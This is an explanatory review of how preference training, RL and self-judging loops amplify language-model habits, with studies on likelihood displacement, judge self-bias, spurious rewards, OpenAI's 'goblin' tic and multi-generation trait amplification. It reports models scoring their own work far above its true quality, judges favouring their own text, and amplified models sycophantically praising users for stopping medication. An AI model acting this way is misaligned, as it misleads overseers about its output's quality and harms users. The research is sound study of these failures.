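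Razin and colleagues studied the fall in the chosen response's probability, which they call *likelihood displacement*. They trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to state whether they agreed with a statement, using a single token so that the contexts couldn't diverge. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they applied DPO to a single prompt. The chosen token's probability fell by at least 21 percentage points at some stage of every run, whereas in the fixed-feature model it would have to rise.

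| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Their explanation is that training also changes the features. The features move in the direction that separates the chosen token from the rejected one in the model's representation, and other tokens that lie in this direction become more likely. Suppose that on a scale from no to yes, the model represents "No" as −1 and "Never" as −2. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" then moves the features by +1, towards "Yes". The chosen response tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two responses more similarly.

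The same problem occurred when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The preferred response in each training pair was a refusal, yet the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations in the model largely prevented the fall, which supports their explanation.

In these results, the chosen token was the model's favourite when DPO began, but it lost its lead to tokens that had been unlikely. Training against rejected responses can therefore weaken a favourite as well as strengthen it through squeezing. The outcome depends on how the model represents the two responses, which the fixed-feature derivation leaves out.

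### When the model wrote the rejected response

Squeezing is strongest when the rejected response is unlikely under the model being trained, as off-policy rejected responses often are. In on-policy DPO, the rejected response is usually likely under the model. The first row of the table of openings shows such a case, in which the rejected opening had a probability of 40% and both of the other openings gained probability.

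If the rejected responses come from a distribution *r*, the average push on the logits is proportional to π − *r*, where π is the model's own distribution. Suppose the model opens with a compliment 60% of the time and the rejected responses do so 20% of the time. The average push on the compliment's logit is then upward and proportional to 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Training against other authors' text therefore strengthens the habits that distinguish the model from those authors. Chosen responses by the same authors push in the opposite direction, but only to the extent that the contexts match.

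If the rejected responses are unselected samples from the model, *r* equals π and the average push is zero. But a judge decides which samples to reject. If it rejects half of the answers with compliments and half of those without, the average stays at zero. If it rejects answers without compliments more often, *r* contains fewer compliments than π, and training makes compliments more common. On-policy sampling removes much of the indirect push towards the model's favourites and makes the result depend more on the judge.

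On-policy training doesn't eliminate squeezing either. A training step against one favourite moves most of the lost probability to the next most likely one, as with classes 6, 9 and 10 in the 50-class model. If the model has several stock openings, rejecting one may make it use the others more. Sampled responses also contain occasional low-probability tokens, and at those positions the effect is as strong as with off-policy data.

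Ren cites experiments in which on-policy DPO often did better than off-policy DPO, and he attributes part of the advantage to weaker squeezing. He offers the same interpretation of SPIN, a method that uses the model's own samples as rejected responses and replies from a fixed dataset as chosen ones. He and Sutherland suspect that on-policy sampling also helps for other reasons.

### Supervised finetuning on both responses

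Fresh samples need a judge to label them, so Ren and Sutherland instead make existing rejected responses more likely before DPO. They run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, then apply DPO as usual. SFT raises the probability of the rejected responses and similar ones, so DPO is no longer lowering the probability of responses the model would almost never write.

They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 examples from Anthropic-HH. Two versions of the model received two epochs of SFT, one with the standard method and the other on both the preferred and rejected replies. Both then received identical DPO. As expected, other responses lost probability more slowly during DPO in the version trained on both replies. The log-probability of that version's top-ranked tokens dropped when DPO began and ended below that of the standard version.

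The team then had both versions answer 1,000 test questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged which answer was more helpful. The table shows how often the version trained on both replies won.

| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The new version was slightly worse before DPO, presumably because it had also learned to imitate the rejected replies. After four epochs, both judges clearly preferred it. With about 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is roughly 1.6 percentage points, so Claude's 52% after two epochs could be noise. The team excluded answers that degenerated into repetition. The new version produced fewer of these, so the figures may understate its advantage.

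The change in the top-ranked tokens supports squeezing as the explanation for the improvement, but the new version was also trained on twice as many replies during SFT, which could also explain it. Training a comparison model on the chosen replies and an equal number of other good ones would test whether the rejected replies themselves caused the improvement. The helpfulness scores also don't measure whether any habit grew more slowly.

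The remedy carries a self-bias risk when developers reject responses because of a particular habit, since SFT on those responses first teaches the model the habit and DPO must then remove it. Ren considers the method generally safe when the rejected response is only slightly worse than the chosen one, but warns against using it with harmful content. He suggests first training on a variety of acceptable responses, or removing the sensitive parts of the rejected responses.

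### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the RL method used for DeepSeek-R1, also trains against responses, because it lowers the probability of answers that score below their group's average. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that correct answers sometimes gain almost no probability from such training, or even lose some. They call this *lazy likelihood displacement* and define it as occurring when the log-probability of a correct answer rises by less than a small constant ε.

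Ren's thesis describes a test on 40 mathematics questions with eight sampled answers each. For most questions, one large update raised the probability of the correct answers more when it left out the wrong answers. This is probably because a wrong answer often contains many correct steps. In one example, the model correctly listed all the primes below 30 but left out 29 when it picked the odd ones, so it answered eight instead of nine. GRPO penalized the whole answer, including the steps it shared with correct solutions.

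Leaving out all wrong answers isn't a good solution, though. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.1% with ordinary GRPO and 39.8% when trained only on correct answers. Deng and colleagues instead weakened the penalty on the tokens in wrong answers that most hindered the correct ones, which raised the average to 41.9%. The average also rose by 0.9 to 2.4 points in the other four models they tested. These gains are small, and one more correct answer on the AIME24 benchmark raises that benchmark's score by 3.3 points.

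*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools over several steps. According to its theorem, displacement is worse when the model gives the wrong response a low probability or represents it much like the correct one. The first condition also strengthens squeezing, and the second is the similarity that Razin and colleagues found in DPO. GRPO samples from the current model, which makes very unlikely responses less common, but right and wrong answers can still resemble each other.

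## When the judge or the reward shares the bias

When a developer trains a model on its own samples, the scores those samples receive largely determine which of its habits grow. A model that judges its own work can strengthen a habit both by showing it often in its samples and by scoring it highly. A separate reward that happens to favour the habit has the same effect. But RL can also strengthen habits that the reward doesn't favour, so a growing habit doesn't prove that the judge is biased.

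### From a biased score to biased training data

In a typical round, the model writes several candidates for each prompt and a judge scores them. The developer keeps the highest-scoring candidate for SFT, or the highest- and lowest-scoring as a pair for DPO, and training makes responses like the highest-scoring ones more probable. A bias in the scores affects the training data only when it changes which candidates are selected, so it has more influence when the candidates are close in quality.

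Suppose our model writes long answers 60% of the time, and the quality of long and short answers alike ranges evenly from 0 to 10. The judge sees the true quality but adds one point to every long answer. If the developer keeps the best of *k* candidates, the share of long answers among the winners is

$$1-0.4\times 0.94^k-0.6\times 0.04^k$$

| Candidates per prompt | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
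| Long answers among the winners | 60% | 65% | 69% | 76% | 85% | 94% |

Two candidates usually differ by several points, so the extra point seldom changes which one wins. Among 32 candidates, several usually come within a point of the best, and the extra point often decides between them. A developer who samples more candidates to get better answers therefore also gets more of the judge's bias. In preference pairs, the bias affects both the chosen and the rejected answers. With 16 candidates, 85% of the chosen answers are long, compared with only 31% of the rejected ones.

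The update then raises the share of long answers. The next round starts from that higher share with the same bonus, so the effect compounds, as it does with any constant filter. If the judge instead took a point off long answers, the same procedure would make them less common.

### How models score text they have revised

In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues measured how far models overrate their own output. They studied *self-refinement*, in which a model writes a response, criticizes it and revises it, keeping the revision only if it scores it higher than the previous version. Self-refinement changes the text but not the model's weights, so the experiment isolates the scoring and selection steps of a training loop.

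Their first statistic is the average difference between the model's score for each of *n* outputs and the output's true quality:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

Here θ̂ᵢ is the model's score for output *i* and θᵢ is the true quality. A positive value means that the model overrates its work on average. An average of zero can still hide a lopsided pattern, such as many slight underestimates and a few large overestimates. The second statistic, *distance skewness*, detects this:

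$$\text{dSkew}=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}|u_i-u_j|}{\sum_{i,j}|u_i+u_j|}$$

Each *u* is one scoring error, and an unbiased judge's errors would be symmetric around zero. Distance skewness ranges from 0 when the errors are symmetric to 1 when they all have the same nonzero value. For example, errors of −2, −2, −2 and +6 average zero, but their distance skewness is 1 − 48/72, or 0.33.

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and DeepSeekMoE 16B. The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, with 100 sentences per language. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. To measure true quality, they mostly used BLEURT, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a reference, rescaled to the same range.

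All six models overrated their own translations, and this bias grew over ten rounds of refinement. It was generally larger in GPT-3.5 and the three open models than in GPT-4 and Gemini. The scores that GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations rose from round to round, but their BLEURT scores did not improve. A graduate student also rated 50 Yoruba translations per model before refinement and after the tenth round, and found no measurable improvement.

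| Model | Bias before refinement | Bias after ten rounds | Distance skewness before | Distance skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |

One test sentence described four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 made a few cosmetic edits, such as changing "At this point" to "Presently". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave the translation a perfect score of 0.

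The other two tasks have exact checks, so a flawed quality measure can't explain the gap. In one, the model had to write a text using about 30 given words. GPT-4's first attempts included them all about 40% of the time and GPT-3.5's about 2%. The share of texts that the models judged complete rose much faster than the true share, which levelled off after about five rounds. In the other, a set of 100 mathematics problems, bias also rose in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

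During refinement, the text moved towards errors that the judge overlooked. The models did not become more lenient judges, since their weights never changed. Some of this shift would happen even with an unbiased judge, because the procedure keeps whatever the judge scores highest, including texts that it overrates by chance. Suppose all drafts are equally good and the judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-scoring of 4 drafts is then overrated by about 5 points on average, and the best of 16 by about 9. Random error could explain some of the rise in bias during refinement, but not the bias of 8 to 20 points beforehand, when no selection had taken place. Scoring the final texts again with a differently worded prompt would remove much of the overrating due to chance.

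Xu and colleagues also tried the selection step of *self-rewarding* training, in which a model trains on the outputs it scored highest. Three models sampled several translations of each Yoruba sentence and picked the best by their own scores. As the number of samples rose from 1 to 32, the bias of the chosen translations increased from 8.8 to 20.9 in LLaMA2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 in Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 in DeepSeekMoE. This matches the pattern in the best-of-*k* example. The team expects training on these translations to increase the bias further, but did not train any models on them.

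Larger models were more resistant to self-bias, which levelled off after the fifth round in LLaMA2-70B but kept growing in the 7B and 13B versions. Accurate feedback from outside the model also reduced the bias.

### Self-preference and real differences in quality

A model that overrates its own text may be a lenient judge of everyone's, so showing self-preference takes a comparison with other authors' text.

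Xu and colleagues had a separate translation system produce 100 translations, which GPT-4 and Gemini underrated on average. GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 then each paraphrased the translations, without being asked to improve them. Translation quality fell, but each model overrated its own paraphrases more than the originals, or underrated them less. This suggests that the models favour text in their own style. It could also reflect a preference for fluent text, whoever writes it, since automatic scores for fluency and understandability had risen during self-refinement while translation quality had not. Having each model score the others' paraphrases would help distinguish these explanations.

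In an earlier study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B each summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by the other models and by people, choosing either the better summary or the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The team presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because reversing the order changed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

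The pairwise scores can show self-preference even without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 gives its own summaries an average of 70% against GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own 50% in the same comparisons. If both judges applied the same standard of quality, the two figures would add up to 100%, because both judges would give each summary the same score. A total of 120% means that at least one judge favours its own summaries. Panickssery and colleagues found totals above 100% for every pair of models. The method can't identify which of the two models is biased. It also doesn't work for comparisons with human summaries, where the models preferred their own most strongly, though some of the human summaries may have been worse.

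To test the role of recognition, the team finetuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries increased roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. Models finetuned for unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, followed the same relationship. In another test, the team labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary was labelled with their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

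The label test is the more direct evidence that authorship itself can sway a judge. The correlation is weaker evidence because finetuning also made the models more confident in all their pairwise choices, which could push both scores away from 50% together. Panickssery and colleagues say the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

Tasks with checkable answers make it easier to separate a judge's bias towards its own output from real differences in quality. If a judge accepts 40% of its own wrong solutions as correct but only 25% of another model's, quality can't explain the 15-point difference, provided that the mistakes are equally hard to spot. In their mathematics test, Xu and colleagues measured how often models accept their own wrong solutions, but not how often they accept another model's. They also leave open whether models favour other models from the same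 family.

Whether a judge recognizes its own text or just favors the style makes little difference to amplification, because in both cases outputs with the model's habits win more comparisons than they should. The difference matters when a developer chooses a remedy, because hiding the author's name helps only if the judge favors the name.

### Biased preference data

A judge's verdicts often train a reward model, which then scores new responses during RL. The reward model learns which features separate winners from losers, but it gets no direct information about why the winners won. If most winning answers are long, it may reward length on prompts the judge never saw. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), by Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, ordinary models gave biased responses more often after training with reward models built on biased preference data. At the checkpoints that won the most quality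 comparisons, Qwen3-4B gave biased responses 21.4% of the time, up from 10.0% before this training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share was 15.0%, up from 11.0%.

The training method also affects how much of an imbalance in the data the model picks up. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built training sets from opinion surveys in which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They varied one group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. They then trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT alone or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO or both.

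On questions that the training data covered, all five training paths made the models more one-sided than their data, whereas in the idealized account SFT reproduces the data's proportions. The increase is amplification relative to the dataset rather than from one generation to the next. It appeared in the models' full probabilities as well as in their most likely answers, so picking the top answer doesn't explain it. When the models reasoned before answering, the result stayed close to the proportions in the data.

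The overshoot was largest after SFT alone or when training ended with DPO, and smallest when it ended with GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's training signal fades as a preference becomes stronger, because it depends on reward differences among samples, and samples that all give the same answer get the same reward. DPO's signal comes from fixed pairs and doesn't fade like this. DPO on a balanced dataset also removed little of a model's existing preference. The experiment varied the opinions directly rather than using a biased judge, but a judge that sided with one group would produce a similarly unbalanced dataset.

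### How correct answers can favour a format

In reasoning tasks, the reward often comes from checking answers against a key. This check doesn't score style, but like any correctness filter, it can still strengthen the styles that are correct more often. Testing this is difficult with most models because their developers don't publish the pretraining data. For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch.

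The pretraining data combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of solved problems, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM contains Python solutions by GPT-3.5, OpenMathInstruct1 contains code solutions by Mixtral, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language by Llama 3.1 405B, so the habits in this experiment came from other models. The team then trained the models on school mathematics problems, mostly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, and rewarded only correct final answers.

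The models quickly settled on a single format. A small model that had seen all three sets wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM format within one pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during the same period. But its output became less varied, and by the end of training it solved slightly fewer problems when allowed 64 attempts at each.

The most common format did not always win. In one small model, 62% of the initial solutions followed OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% followed TinyGSM, but TinyGSM won. Selection for correctness can produce this kind of reversal. If TinyGSM solutions were correct twice as often, an update that raised the probability of all correct answers by the same factor would double the ratio of TinyGSM to OpenMathInstruct1 solutions in each round, from 28:62 to 56:62 and then to 112:62.

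Initial accuracy doesn't explain every case. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. But the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant, and final accuracy was lower. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three datasets came to answer mostly in ordinary language, which was its least common format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM. The researchers attribute the difference between sizes to the larger model's greater capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language. If so, a format's potential for improvement during training matters as well as its initial accuracy.

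In most of the runs, the format that was most accurate at the start became dominant. RL therefore amplified a format learned in pretraining in every case, but not always the one the model used most often before RL.

Smaller quirks also grew during RL. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed single and double quotation marks around the comments that open its programs, then settled on one kind. The choice can't affect whether the answer is right, so under a correctness reward the habit should simply drift, unless it tends to occur alongside features that do help. The result from this one model is compatible with either explanation.

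The training method affected the speed of the shift. With a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, the model still produced some solutions in other formats, and accuracy was about the same. GRPO led to the same kind of convergence as PPO, though less smoothly. In *expert iteration*, the team sampled 64 solutions per problem, removed duplicates and incorrect solutions, and finetuned the original model on the rest. Several rounds produced only a mild shift towards one format. Zhao and colleagues think this was probably because each round restarted from the original model, which fits the general difference between reset and continual training.

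### When the reward is random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed all information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO under five rewards. The table shows the gain in accuracy from each on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| A response gets the reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
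| its answer matches the majority of 64 earlier samples | 27.1 |
| its answer matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A random reward raises and lowers the probability of every kind of response equally often, so the expected first update is zero, as with unselected samples in SFT. Yet random rewards produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. They did not produce similar gains in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, some of which got worse.

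The team found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code more often as its accuracy rose. Before training, about 65% of its solutions included code, although it couldn't run the code. After training with a spurious reward, such as the coin toss, the share was around 90% or higher. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time and those without 28.0%, so writing code more often should raise accuracy.

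But the increase in code use accounts for only part of the gain. With 65% of solutions using code, the accuracy rates with and without code give 49.4% overall. At 90%, they give 57.6%, an increase of 8 points, and even a model that always used code would reach only 60.9%. Most of the 21-point rise must therefore come from higher accuracy on solutions with code, solutions without it, or both. The calculation also assumes that code would help just as much on the problems the model had been solving without it.

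The first version of the paper did not settle what caused the effect. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Clipping stops a reward from changing a token's probability further once training has moved it past a set limit in the direction the reward favours.

The clipping limits are proportional to a token's starting probability, so they affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. Suppose the limits are 20% above and below the starting probability. A token that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which no probability can reach, and a lower limit of 68%, so clipping can stop it from falling but not from rising. For a token that starts at 2%, the limits are 2.4% and 1.6%, so clipping can stop movement in both directions. With random rewards, the likely token gains probability on average. Training would then strengthen whatever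 the model already does most, even without a judge.

Later work disputes how much of the gain this explains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes two rival explanations. The first is that Qwen had memorized test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The original experiments offer some support for this, since the rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on competition problems from 2025, written after the models' training cutoff.

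The other explanation is that strong models write few wrong answers, so random rewards reinforce fewer errors by chance. Its supporters calculate that the clipping bias is too small to matter, and they report gains in models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how spread out the model's probabilities are, and that the paper's training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. This doesn't rule out memorization, because the evidence for memorization concerns the test problems.

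Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations with OLMo 2, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. They took one checkpoint from the end of general pretraining and one from early in the next phase, which used more curated and task-focused data. They trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination. The problems were synthetic, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

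| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so the quality of the responses can't fully explain the gains. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't yet use reliably. However, the averages need care because a single run in the second row reached 80%, while the other 15 averaged about 14%, almost exactly where they had started. That looks more like drift with one lucky run than a general improvement. The last row is stronger evidence, because the mean gain remains close to 12 points without the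 best run.

Another test used random tokens in place of the questions. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the entire prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. A reward with no information can therefore strengthen the behaviour that the prompt brings out, at least in some runs.

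*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, partly because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Under most of the explanations, a developer can't conclude that a reward favours a habit merely because the habit grew during RL. A comparison run with random rewards helps show how much growth the training procedure produces by itself, and *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a routine control.

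### OpenAI's goblins

One case from a commercial product involved both a reward that favoured a habit and the reuse of the model's output. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors and were still uncommon enough that the company was not alarmed. A few months later, staff and users noticed a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

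Most mentions of "goblin" came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that added instructions to be playful, enthusiastic and unpretentious. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. The instruction to be playful explains some of the difference, but none of the instructions mentioned goblins.

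OpenAI then audited the rewards from RL training, using its coding tool, Codex, to help compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

Because the audit compared outputs for the same task, its result can't be explained by some tasks calling for more mentions of goblins. The comparison doesn't show whether the reward responded to the words themselves or to the playful style around them. Either would make the words more common, because the update raises the probability of the whole response. The 76.2% figure reflects only the direction of the difference in each dataset, and OpenAI reports neither the size of the differences nor whether the reward came from a language model. The audit therefore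 shows that the reward favoured the habit, but not that a judge favoured its own writing.

The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't explain why goblins also turned up elsewhere. OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the prompt, and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For rare words, an equal relative rise means an equal rise in log-probability. Training on Nerdy prompts raised the log-probability of these words almost as much on other prompts, as the AKG decomposition would predict if the two kinds of prompt had a similarity close to 1 for this habit. The absolute rise was still far larger with the Nerdy prompt, because the words were already much more common there.

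OpenAI also describes a second route, in which RL responses are reused in SFT. A tic that the reward has made more common enters the SFT data, and training on that data makes it even more common. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. By then, training of GPT-5.5 had already begun. That model never launched with the personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI left the Nerdy responses out of the comparison. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning such creatures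 unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

The evidence for the first route is fairly strong. Mentions without the persona rose during the same training that rewarded only responses with the persona. SFT data from earlier models could have made the words more common at the start of that training, but would not easily explain why they became more common during it, in step with the rewarded responses.

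The only evidence for the second route is that the words were in the SFT data. OpenAI doesn't report what share of the examples contained them, whether that share exceeded the model's existing rate, or how a model trained without those examples behaved. If the examples mentioned goblins no more often than the model already did, SFT would have preserved the habit without strengthening it. The rise in GPT-5.5 may have come directly from the same faulty reward, because its training started before OpenAI found the problem. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 started from an earlier model's parameters, which could have carried the habit over even if the words weren't in its training data.

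The fixes don't separate the effects of the two routes either, because the company removed the reward and filtered the data together. Mentions fell after mid-March because retiring the persona removed the prompt that elicited most of them, but the model's weights didn't change. Separating the routes would take four training runs from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of with or without the Nerdy reward and with or without the creature-word examples in SFT. If goblin mentions increased only in the runs with the reward, transfer during RL would be enough to explain the increase. If they also increased in the run with only the SFT examples, the model's own reused output would be strengthening the habit without further use of the reward.

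## What experiments over several generations found

OpenAI had to reconstruct its loop from logs and old training data. Researchers who build a loop on purpose can choose where each generation starts, measure a trait after every round and repeat the run. Of four such studies, the one by Roe and colleagues found that traits seldom grow under supervised finetuning, but the other three reported biases that increased over successive rounds.

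### Planted traits under supervised finetuning

Roe and colleagues planted seven traits in models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. The traits were "bliss" (a mystical, gushing tone), superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, harmful advice such as reckless investment tips, and wariness of Nvidia's shares. To create a seed model, the team finetuned an initial model on a few example responses that displayed a trait. The seed model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and relationships, and the team finetuned the initial model on those answers. The resulting model wrote the answers for the next cycle. Almost all the supervised finetuning (SFT) runs used this method, called reset training because each cycle starts again from the initial model.

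Small changes in the amount of data strongly affected the results. With 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, superstitious optimism rose past the team's 15-point threshold for amplification. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Hopelessness was just as erratic. In Qwen3-4B, it rose from about 2 before training to between 83 and 99 with 14, 16 or 20 seed examples, but returned to its original level with neighbouring numbers of examples. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B was no more predictable, showing the same pattern at 18, 20 and 22 examples.

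Random sampling is a more likely cause than steady amplification, because amplification shouldn't make a trait disappear when two more examples of it are added. In a sample of 30 answers, a 60% tendency has a standard error of 9 points, so the answers used to train one cycle can easily misrepresent the previous cycle's tendency. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it persisted for 20 cycles. This matches the drift model, which predicts that larger samples make a trait more stable without making it grow.

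The team also tested free-form documents, to imitate web text that enters later training. Models of 1 to 32 billion parameters continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. Each cycle again started from the initial model. Only 12 of 270 runs (4%) met the threshold for amplification. Five of these involved bliss, five involved wariness of Nvidia and two involved harmful advice. In the clearest cases, Qwen3-32B amplified bliss and harmful advice with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50.

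The threshold may have pushed this count both up and down. It uses the highest score from the fourth cycle on, so noise in any one of those cycles could produce a large rise, especially with only 12 test questions per trait. But the scale ends at 100, so a seed model that already scored above 85 could not rise enough to qualify.

### Repeating the runs that amplified

Roe and colleagues tested whether the rare successes were luck by rerunning SFT settings in which a trait had grown, ten more times each. In one set of repeats, they kept the original seed model and changed the random seeds for every later step. In the other, they also retrained the seed model. The table shows how many repeats amplified the trait.

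| Trait | Same seed model | Retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, reset training | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continual training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Superstitious optimism | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Wariness of Nvidia | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The rate of one success in 170 partly reflects seed models that never acquired the trait, so it doesn't prove that the original growth was chance. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, and two more examples raised it above 80. Because the score changes so sharply with a few examples, retraining with a new random seed often produces a model without the trait, and later cycles then have nothing to amplify.

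Repeating a run with the same seed model is therefore the better test of the loop itself. Across all traits except hopelessness, only 7 of 110 such repeats showed growth, so chance probably explains most of the original cases. Hopelessness grew in 36 of 60, too often for chance alone. Something about those seed models made the trait grow, possibly their tendency to repeat themselves. Llama's amplified runs ended in repeated apologies, and repetitive text is easy for the next model to learn.

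Amplification under SFT usually made the text much worse. The superstitious-optimism run ended in strings of lucky emojis, which the judge still gave nearly the maximum score for the trait. Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, because a developer would notice the damage. Sycophancy is a worrying exception, because the amplified models fell back on stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent. They applauded users for stopping their medication or maxing out every credit card.

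### Preference training that favours the newest model

Growth was far more reliable in the team's DPO experiments. The team planted a trait in Qwen3-4B with 100 preference pairs, then trained the same model further in each cycle. The chosen responses came from the newest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This setup imitates users who always prefer the latest model's responses.

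No judge reads the responses in this setup, but the labels still select for the trait. Suppose the original model writes long answers 60% of the time and the newest one 70%. The chosen responses then contain 10 percentage points more long answers than the rejected ones, so training favours length. If that raises the share to 75%, the difference in the next cycle is 15 points, and training favours length more strongly. Each cycle used its own starting checkpoint as the reference model, so the DPO penalty limited how far the model moved within a cycle, but not how far it moved from the original over many cycles.

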